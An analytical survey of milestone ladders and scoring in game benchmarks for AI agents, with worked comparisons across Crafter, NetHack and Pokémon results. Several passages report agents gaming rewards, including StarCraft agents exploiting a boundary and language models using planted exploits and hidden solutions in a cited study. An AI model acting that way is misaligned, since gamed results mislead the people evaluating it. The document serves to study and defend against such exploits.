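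The ladder does give the higher return to the better plan, so this isn't quite reward hacking. Suppose picking up the table takes 5 seconds, or 100 steps. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, the delay reduces the cobblestone reward by about 10%, or 0.1 points. The stone pickaxe is worth a full point, which more than makes up for this if the agent can make it soon afterwards. But an agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has not experienced that reward. It may learn to hurry to the cobblestone and then rarely get the chance to discover the pickaxe reward.

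Neither giving the reward only once nor improving the verifier can solve this problem. A designer could reward the agent for still having the table when it starts to mine, but that would add another reward the agent could exploit. The researchers relied on the habits the agent had learned from human players, who usually take their tools with them.

None of the accounts discussed here describes an agent that died early to collect the easy milestones again in the next episode. The Minecraft experiment guarded against this by not ending the ten-minute episode when the character died. Instead, the character dropped its items and reappeared near the starting point. If the software had cleared its count of rewarded items at each death, the agent could have died and earned the reward for its first eight logs again.

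### A real result by an unintended route

In a second case from the StarCraft benchmark, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which plays fairly well, then took over and won the battles. Jakob Foerster, another researcher on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards in early experiments were rising as hoped, and that the team discovered the behavior when they watched the games.

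These agents found an exploit even though they received no intermediate rewards, so rewarding only the final goal doesn't prevent every exploit. Their wins met the game's victory condition, so checking the engine state for victory would have confirmed them. The designers had to change what happened at the boundary.

A recent run of Pokémon Emerald takes this much further. It is a tool-assisted run, which means that a person worked out the exact inputs in advance with the help of an emulator. No AI agent was involved. CasualPokePlayer (2026), in *GBA Pokémon*, finishes the game in 8 minutes and 35 seconds with a single battle against the rival. The method relies on several weaknesses in the game's code:

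1. The player times the start of the game to control its random numbers, and so chooses the identification numbers of the player and the first Pokémon.
2. After the rival battle, the player catches a second Pokémon, which gives access to the computer where the game stores Pokémon.
3. The player saves several times and resets the console between the writing of one section of the save file and the next. Each section has its own error check, but the file as a whole has none, so the game accepts a mixture of old and new data.
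4. In this mixture, one storage slot combines a real Pokémon's identification numbers with empty data. The game uses the numbers to decrypt the data, and the result is a species that doesn't exist.
5. The name of this species is too long for the memory set aside for it, and it overwrites an address that the game uses when the player picks up a Pokémon. The game then runs the names of the storage boxes as if they were program code.
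6. The player has chosen box names that make the game jump to GameClear, the function for completing the game.

A verifier that waited for GameClear to run would count this as a completed game. But the function running wouldn't prove that the player had beaten the gym leaders, because engine state can prove that a condition holds without showing how it came about.

### Checking the route

An order check accepts a milestone only if its prerequisites are already in the unlock record. In Pokémon Emerald, it would reject an ending reached without gym badges. In the NetHack task, it could require the agent to have reached the Oracle's level, which would have exposed an agent that was still on the first level.

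The software has to record each prerequisite when the player meets it. A player who can run code inside the game could presumably use a longer program to switch on the flags for all eight badges just before the ending. That run would pass a check made only at the end, but a record kept at every step would show all eight flags switching on at the same moment.

Order checks also make it more harmful when the verifier fails to detect a milestone. Suppose a ladder has 12 milestones in a fixed order, and the verifier misses each one in 2% of cases, independently. Without an order check, it recognises the last milestone in 98% of the episodes in which the agent reaches it. If it also requires the other 11 to be on record, the figure falls to about 78%. A designer should therefore require only necessary steps and look for lasting evidence of them, such as a badge the player still holds.

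For a replay check, the benchmark stores the starting state and every input, then plays them back in a clean copy of the game. Others can try to reproduce the Emerald run because the submission gives the emulator and its version, specifies that the recording starts when the console is switched on, and includes a hash, a short code that can identify a file. A replay would expose an agent that had changed the game's memory from outside, because the inputs alone wouldn't produce the same result. The Emerald run would pass because its recorded inputs and resets do produce the ending, but a reviewer could see how they produced it.

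A benchmark can also restrict the agent's inputs. The Emerald run requires resetting the console at precise moments, so an agent that can only press the game's buttons couldn't copy it exactly.

Plausibility limits flag results that normal play is unlikely to produce. The top human speedrunner in the PokéAgent Challenge took 18 minutes to reach and beat the first gym leader, so a run that finishes the whole game in under nine minutes should be reviewed. A CoastRunners score higher than any boat could earn by completing the course should be reviewed too. Flagged results should not be rejected automatically, because a good agent may also beat human records by playing well.

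### How often it happens

Case reports show that a particular exploit is possible, but not how often agents use exploits. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna and colleagues, contains 26 anecdotes. Researchers provided 16 of them first-hand, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. The editors looked for surprising behaviour, and several anecdotes describe discoveries rather than cheating. Nobody knows how many training runs produced nothing worth reporting, or how many exploits went unnoticed because no one watched the agent play.

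In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in 21 text-based games to measure how often language models used them, and recorded each use automatically. While playing, the models could browse a simulated file system that held a hidden solution, source code with a bug, or the opponent's instructions, depending on the game. Each of the 12 models played five sessions of three games in every environment.

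On average, the models used an exploit in 17.2% of sessions. The rate was 34.8% for the planted bugs and 12.7% for the hidden solutions. Individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. In a separate experiment with three puzzles, most models cheated more as the puzzles became harder. If the same holds for milestone ladders, this is another reason to check the hardest milestones by hand.

Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced their use but didn't eliminate it. In a word-guessing game where models retained memory of earlier rounds, a model that cheated once almost always cheated again.

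These figures don't measure the exploit rate in ordinary game benchmarks, because Roth and colleagues planted the exploits and an agent that can only press buttons has no files to search. They also counted a session if the model used an exploit in any of its three games, so the average rate per game could be from 5.7% to 17.2%. Opening the hidden solution counted as an exploit even if the model didn't use what it read.

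Researchers also disagree about what counts as reward hacking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the term "unearned pass" for a result that receives credit without meeting the intended requirements. It treats an unearned pass as reward hacking only if there is enough evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the grading. The definition by Skalse and colleagues doesn't require intent, since it compares only the proxy and the true reward. The Minecraft agent with the useless crafting table would count under their definition, whether or not its network represented the table as fake.

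### When an exploit is fair play

The Emerald run broke no rules. CasualPokePlayer entered it in a category called "save glitch" and listed save corruption among its objectives, and the speedrunning site TASVideos accepted it. Eating a yellow mold is also an ordinary move in NetHack, and a CoastRunners player who cares only about points would probably do best by staying in the lagoon.

Whether such a result is a failure depends on the claim it is supposed to support. The Emerald run is good evidence that someone can reach the game's ending in under nine minutes, but it is almost no evidence of the ability to win gym battles, which most people would assume of an agent that had "completed Pokémon Emerald". A benchmark can avoid this confusion by specifying in advance which routes count and ranking runs that use glitches separately.

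Not everything that looks wrong to an expert should be excluded. Dharna and colleagues mention the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls that the move so shocked Go players that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move was legal, and it helped AlphaGo win the game.

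## How the choice of ladder changes measured progress

After a verifier records which milestones each agent reached, the benchmark converts that record into a score. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same agents in opposite orders based on the same games.

### Crafter's score

Hafner reports two numbers for every agent that plays Crafter. One is the return, which is close to the number of achievements the agent unlocks per episode. The other is the Crafter score:

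$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

Here N is the number of achievements, 22, and sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The score is nearly a geometric mean, the Nth root of N numbers multiplied together. Adding 1 to each rate and subtracting 1 at the end stops a single 0% from reducing the whole score to zero.

Suppose two agents both average five achievements per episode. One unlocks the same five in every episode and no others, so its score is 101^(5/22) − 1, or about 1.9. The other unlocks all 22 in 22.7% of its episodes and none in the rest, so its score is 22.7.

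Hafner wanted this difference. He considers it a meaningful improvement when an agent goes from collecting a diamond in 0% of episodes to 1%, but not when it goes from collecting wood in 90% to 95%. Measured by return, the wood gain is worth five times as much as the diamond gain. In the score, the diamond gain multiplies 1 + S by about 1.032 and the wood gain multiplies it by about 1.0024, so the diamond gain counts roughly 13 times as much.

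The two measures rank PPO and Rainbow (an algorithm based on Q-learning) differently in Hafner's original tests. DreamerV2 is the predecessor of DreamerV3.

| | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter score | 4.3 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| Return | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Sum of the 22 success rates (achievements per episode) | 5.2 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

PPO has the higher score and Rainbow the higher return. Part of this could have been a matter of timing, because Hafner calculates the score from all episodes in the million training steps but the return only from those in the last 100,000. The bottom row rules that out as the whole explanation. It uses the same episodes as the score, and Rainbow still comes out ahead. (The returns also vary more between measurements than the scores do, so Rainbow's lead is less certain than PPO's.)

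PPO scored higher than Rainbow because of a few rare successes. It collected stone in 3.0% of episodes, placed stone in 1.7%, collected coal in 0.4% and built a furnace in 0.1%. Rainbow collected stone in 0.2% and achieved the other three in 0.0%. Together, these differences gave PPO one extra achievement every 20 episodes. If PPO had only matched Rainbow on these four achievements, its score would have been about 4.0, below Rainbow's. The agents' usual behavior differed much more in fighting zombies, since Rainbow defeated one in 39.6% of episodes and PPO in 2.0%.

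Which agent is better depends on the researcher's goal. PPO had started to discover the branch of the game that leads to iron and diamonds, and the score reflects this early. Someone who needed an agent to do as much as possible in its next episode would choose Rainbow.

The score also separates agents that play without any reward. RND, an agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations, scored 2.0, compared with 1.6 for an agent that pressed buttons at random. But RND's return was lower, at 0.7 compared with 2.1. Much of the gap in return comes from one achievement, waking up after sleep, which the random agent unlocked in 93.6% of episodes and RND in 7.8%. RND collected wood about twice as often as the random agent.

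Human experts scored 50.5 but unlocked an average of 63% of the achievements, so the score isn't the percentage of the game they completed. They unlocked all 22 achievements in five games out of 100. They planted a sapling in only 24% of games, while the random agent did so in 44.6%. Many experts presumably didn't bother, because a player can survive without planting one.

### Different percentages for the same game

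*BALROG* also uses Crafter but grades agents by the plain share of achievements they unlock. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 33.1% when given text descriptions of the game. DreamerV2 did slightly better by this measure, with 7.8 of the 22 achievements per episode, or 35.6%. Comparing GPT-4o's 33.1% with the 10.0% that DreamerV2 received under Crafter's own scoring would wrongly suggest that the language model was more than three times as good.

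The weakest model in the same test, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, reached 12.7%. This also looks better than DreamerV2's 10.0%, but on the plain average the Llama model is close to the random agent, which scored 10.3%.

These conversions score the results with the same formula but don't make the tests equivalent. DreamerV2 had to learn from images, and its average includes the early episodes, when it played poorly. GPT-4o had a list of the achievements in its instructions and played only ten episodes, with no training on the game during the test.

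The same problem affects comparisons over time. Under the same rules, PPO scored 4.6 in Hafner's paper and 15.6 after Moon and colleagues improved it. Their own method reached 21.8. The SEA algorithm's 75.5 isn't comparable with these scores because both the game and the training budget were different.

The roughly 90% that Matthews and colleagues report for PPO after a billion steps is a percentage of the maximum return, not a Crafter score. An agent that averages 90% of the achievements could have a Crafter score of 90 if it unlocked each one in 90% of episodes, but only about 65 if it never unlocked two of them and always unlocked most of the others. A chart of 4.6, 21.8, 75.5 and 90 would mix two formulas, two sets of rules and three training budgets, even though it would look like steady progress on one test.

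Longer training changes what agents can do. In Hafner's million-step tests, none of the agents learned to use iron. When he trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it occasionally made iron tools, and it learned to dig shelters and close the entrances with stones. Measuring progress from one algorithm to another therefore requires the same training budget for both, or at least a curve of their results at several budgets.

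Measuring success at a single milestone, such as finding a diamond in Minecraft, removes the need to weight milestones, but the success rate still depends on the test conditions. Suppose an agent that already has an iron pickaxe finds a diamond in 10% of 15-minute searches. If its chance of finding one stays the same in each 15-minute period, it will succeed in 34% of hour-long searches. The diamond tasks for DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 differ in episode length and controls, so the difference between their diamond rates doesn't measure how much the algorithm improved.

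### NetHack progress as a chance of winning

In place of NetHack's in-game score, *BALROG*'s designers estimate how close an agent is to winning. They took a large set of recorded human games and calculated how often players went on to win after reaching each dungeon level. They did the same for experience levels, which a character gains mainly by killing monsters. This gives two curves, p_D and p_X. If d is the deepest dungeon level an agent reaches and x its highest experience level, its progress is

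$$\text{progress} = \max\left(p_D(d),\; p_X(x)\right)$$

The first level on each curve counts as 0% and winning the game as 100%.

This measure has a clearer meaning than a total of points for gold, monsters and identified potions, and an agent can't raise it by collecting gold. It also gives later levels more weight based on data about how many people survive that far, so a designer doesn't have to guess how much harder those levels are.

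The percentage for each dungeon level is the chance that a typical human who reached it will win. People who reach the tenth level have usually gathered armour, weapons and experience on the way, and these help them win. An agent that runs straight downstairs, or falls through a series of holes, gets the same credit on arrival, though it may be about to die and have almost no chance of winning.

Another problem with taking the higher of the two values is that an agent gets no credit for being strong in both. Reaching a deep level counts fully even if the character is weak, as does reaching a high experience level without ever leaving the first floor. The deepest level reached also stops changing once the player turns back towards the surface with the Amulet, so for a large part of a winning game, only gaining experience adds progress until the win itself.

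### The same NetHack games under several measures

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) report in-game score, *BALROG* progress and dungeon level for the same agents. They tested 14 language models in two main setups. In one, the model chose individual game commands, such as moving one square north. In the other, it chose from 78 ready-made skills, short programs for tasks such as exploring, fighting or going downstairs. Most models played 64 episodes in each setup.

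The skills helped on every measure, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which one a reader looks at:

| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.4 |
| *BALROG* progress | 0.69% | 1.98% | 2.9 |
| In-game score | 84 | 318 | 3.8 |
| Episodes that reached level 2 | 13.3% | 71.9% | 5.4 |
| Levels below the starting level | 0.19 | 1.88 | 10 |
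| Episodes that reached level 4 | 1.3% | 28.6% | 21 |
| Episodes that reached level 6 | 0.1% | 11.7% | 105 |
| Episodes that reached level 8 | 0.0% | 3.6% | undefined |

The top row and the row with a ratio of 10 contain the same information. Every agent starts on level 1, so an average level of 1.19 means the agents descended only 0.19 levels on average. Subtracting the starting level from both averages makes the skills look four times as helpful.

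The ratio of 105 is much less reliable than it looks. One success in 64 episodes by one of the 14 models would give the rounded average of 0.1% reported for single commands. In that case, the ratio would have been undefined if that episode had failed, and a second success would have halved it. The percentages are more useful here, since an increase from 0.1% to 11.7% is plainly large.

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with PPO. The training rewarded every increase in the in-game score. Their abstract says that the agents with skills gained 7.2 times as much in dungeon level as the agents with single commands. The other two measures give a different picture:

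| Average of the two models | Single commands, before → after | Skills, before → after | Gain with skills ÷ gain without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.13 → 1.50 | 2.47 → 5.18 | 7.2 |
| In-game score | 29 → 269 | 197 → 612 | 1.7 |
| *BALROG* progress | 0.21% → 1.74% | 1.54% → 3.91% | 1.5 |

The score of the agents without skills rose by a factor of nine, compared with three for the agents with skills. This is poor evidence that the agents without skills learned more, because even a small gain can multiply a score that starts near zero.

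The agents without skills increased their score greatly but descended only about a third of a level further on average. They had learned to earn points near the start, as many teams' agents did in the 2021 NetHack competition. *BALROG* progress was meant to correct for this, but does so only in part.

Two results for Qwen-3.5-4B show where the correction fails. The agent with single commands had more progress after training than the agent with skills had before any training (1.94% versus 1.49%), but the agent with skills got almost a full level deeper on average (2.45 versus 1.54).

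Experience levels probably explain this, although Cupiał and colleagues don't report them separately. The evidence is clearer for Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, which reached an average dungeon level of 1.05 with single commands. It can therefore have left the first level in no more than about 5% of its episodes, yet its progress was 1.45%. Staying on the first dungeon level earns no progress, so almost all of that must have come from experience. Gemma-4-E2B, a much smaller model that used skills, reached level 1.86 but was credited with only 1.05%.

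This may be fair, since a stronger character has a better chance of surviving later and diving without preparation is likely to end in death. A benchmark could still report the two components separately, so that readers could distinguish an agent that fights cautiously from one that explores recklessly.

### Checkpoints of unequal length

Adding up milestones treats the step from one to the next as the same amount of progress each time. VideoGameBench takes a different approach. It finds the time at which each checkpoint appears in a video walkthrough and converts the furthest checkpoint an agent reaches into a share of the video's length. (The paper also describes a scheme in which every checkpoint counts equally, but its discussion of the results uses the walkthrough times.)

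No model got past the first checkpoint of any game, but their scores differ because checkpoints in different games are worth different amounts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, which gave them 4.8% for that game, and GPT-4o reached the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, which gave it 0.9%. The benchmark averages over ten games, so the first two models score 0.48% overall and GPT-4o scores 0.09%. If Zhang and colleagues had counted checkpoints instead, all three models would have tied.

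The time limits in the paper are 20 times as long as the walkthroughs, so the Kirby video lasts about 19 minutes and the Pokémon video about 11 hours and 20 minutes. These percentages therefore put the Kirby checkpoint about 55 seconds into the game and the Pokémon checkpoint about six minutes in. GPT-4o got further in Pokémon than in Kirby, measured in minutes of human play, but received less than a fifth of the credit because Pokémon is a much longer game.

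Pooling the seven public games by length would reverse the ranking. Their walkthroughs last about 21.4 hours in total. GPT-4o's six minutes of progress are 0.48% of that, and the other models' 55 seconds are 0.07%. Weighting each game equally makes sense if the aim is to test a range of abilities, because pooling by time would make the benchmark mostly a test of Pokémon. But with only one run per model on each game, neither ranking is much evidence of which model is better.

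The choice of games also affects the overall score. VideoGameBench Lite uses three games and pauses them while the model thinks. Claude and Gemini score 1.6% there, more than three times their result on the full benchmark, but they reached the same Kirby checkpoint in both. The whole increase comes from dividing their 4.8% Kirby score by three games instead of ten. Pausing did help GPT-4o reach that checkpoint, and Zhang and colleagues say that all the models played better when the game paused, but the published checkpoint scores mostly don't reflect this improvement.

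Walkthrough time has its own weaknesses as a measure of difficulty. A long conversation adds minutes even if the player only has to keep pressing a button, while a puzzle the person in the video already knew how to solve may add few. The measured time also depends on which video the designers picked.

A simple count of milestones is harder to interpret in *ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to play Pokémon Emerald and The Legend of Zelda: The Minish Cap from YouTube videos. When an agent gets stuck, the system looks for videos that resemble its recent play, estimates which buttons the players pressed, and trains the agent to imitate them. The researchers chose 12 milestones per game from online walkthroughs and used them only to measure progress over eight hours, not as rewards.

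ASH averaged 11.2 milestones in Pokémon, compared with 9.3 for the strongest alternative. In Zelda, the averages were 9.9 and 7.8. A lead of about two milestones could represent a few minutes of play or several hours, depending on which milestones they were. In tests of ASH's components, long-term memory added 2.5 milestones and a better training schedule added another 1.5. Both changes helped, but the larger gain doesn't necessarily represent a longer stretch of the game.

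ASH was also close to the top of the Pokémon ladder. Its average of 11.2 means that at least two of its 12 playthroughs reached the last milestone, after which the count couldn't rise any further. A longer ladder might have shown a bigger lead. The 12 playthroughs came from only three training runs, each with four agents sharing a policy, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

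Schneider and colleagues also give conflicting figures for the alternatives to ASH. In their results section, they say that none got beyond the eighth milestone in Pokémon or the sixth in Zelda, but then the averages they report, 9.3 and 7.8, would be impossible. ASH leads in both sets of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

In a later test, the finished Pokémon agent restarted the game from the beginning with learning turned off. It reached the milestones faster than the original agents had, because it already had the skills they had to acquire along the way. If the restarted and original agents eventually reached the same point, their final milestone counts would be the same and only their times would differ.

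### Why public Pokémon runs are hard to compare

Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach the first checkpoint of Pokémon Crystal in VideoGameBench, although it had completed the very similar Pokémon Blue in a public livestream, Gemini Plays Pokémon. Both results can be correct because the setups differed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the livestream's harness had tools for finding routes and managing memory, and that its developer changed it several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions. VideoGameBench allowed no such help beyond a general description of the game. It also kept the game running while the model thought, and the researchers ended runs early when they saw too little progress.

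Even that description contained mistakes. The instructions for Pokémon Crystal described the opening of Pokémon Red and Blue, in which the player starts in Pallet Town and chooses between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle. Crystal starts in another town and offers three other Pokémon. Nobody knows whether this made a difference, and GPT-4o reached its checkpoint anyway, but it is another difference between the tests that produced the two Gemini results.

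The livestream shows what a model and its tools could achieve together, but not how much of the result came from the model, since there was no run without the tools. The NetHack experiments by Cupiał and colleagues include such a comparison. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 3% of episodes with single commands and in 84% with the library of skills. The model and the game were the same, so the difference came from the actions the model could choose.

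GPT-5 scored 1.78% on *BALROG* progress without skills and 4.64% with them. The best result in *BALROG*'s own 2024 tests was 1.57%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. Moving to the newer model therefore seems to have mattered much less than changing the harness. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figure comes from five episodes and the two studies didn't use identical settings.

Step counts are no easier to compare. In VideoGameBench Lite, each step counts as one second of play toward the run limit. The ASH agents choose an action every quarter of a second, so 1,000 of their decisions take a little over four minutes. Elsewhere in the same paper, six hours of play equals 1.3 million environment steps, or about 60 per second, so 1,000 of those steps last only 17 seconds. A PokéAgent step may contain several button presses. A claim that one agent beat a gym in half as many steps as another means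 very little unless both developers counted the same thing.

Completion percentages for Pokémon Emerald also depend on the choice of milestones. The PokéAgent Challenge has 15 milestones and *ASH* has 12, and each team made its own list. If one agent completed all 12 and another completed all 15, those results wouldn't show which had got further in the game. Comparing the agents would require saved games or recordings, so that someone could apply the same checks to both.

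### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

A benchmark that records only the final goal can make steady improvement look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a game has ten milestones in a fixed order, and an agent has the same chance of getting from each one to the next. The table shows how three measures change as that chance rises.

| Chance of passing each stage | Milestones reached, out of 10 | Crafter-style score | Episodes that reach the end |
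|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.1 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 14.6 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 29.5 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 56.1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 7.6 | 75.4 | 59.9% |

If the agent's success rate at each stage rose from 50% to 70%, someone who tested it on 20 episodes would probably see no completed games, even though the average number of milestones would have more than doubled. With further improvement, the agent would appear to start winning suddenly. The milestone count also accelerates, because improvements at every stage compound, but it shows progress much earlier.

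Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a related argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Larger models seemed to acquire some skills abruptly, and the paper attributes many of these jumps to all-or-nothing measures. Improvement looked smoother with measures that gave credit for partly correct answers.

The NetHack results fit this pattern. Replacing single commands with skills multiplied the average dungeon level by 2.4 and raised the share of episodes that reached level 8 from zero to 3.6%. A researcher would have reported a new ability if they had recorded only visits to level 8, but a moderate improvement if they had recorded only the average level.

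Even if an agent's chance of passing each stage increased gradually, the jump in its win rate can still be a real improvement. Winning is what a NetHack player cares about, and an agent that wins 35% of its games is very different from one that wins 0.1%. A smooth curve also depends on having milestones in the right places. If an agent lacks one essential skill, such as crossing water, its progress may stop at the water for months and then jump when it learns to cross it. Adding milestones before the water wouldn't let researchers predict when that will happen.

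*BALROG*'s NetHack measure can produce a jump of this kind at the very end. The best average in 2024 was 1.57%, while the GPT-6 Astra win that Kenny reports would count as 100% by definition. Astra won on its third attempt, so its average over the three would be at least 33%. Most of that increase comes from one completed game, and more attempts would show how often Astra can repeat it.

A finer ladder isn't automatically better, because someone has to decide what each extra step means. ASH finds its own steps by grouping similar moments from many players' videos, and it uses them to decide when an agent is stuck. One eight-hour Pokémon run produced 2,200 groups. People checked a sample of 400 and judged that only 48% showed a single important moment in the game. The groups were still useful as memories, since agents that remembered them reached 7.75 milestones in four hours, compared with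 6.00 for agents that remembered random frames. A progress score that counted all 2,200 groups would be smoother than one with 12 milestones, but about half of its steps wouldn't mark anything a player would recognise as progress.

Publishing the success rates for all milestones lets readers choose how to combine them. Hafner lists all 22 rates for each agent, so readers can calculate both the Crafter score and the plain average, and can see that PPO's narrow lead comes from occasionally collecting stone.
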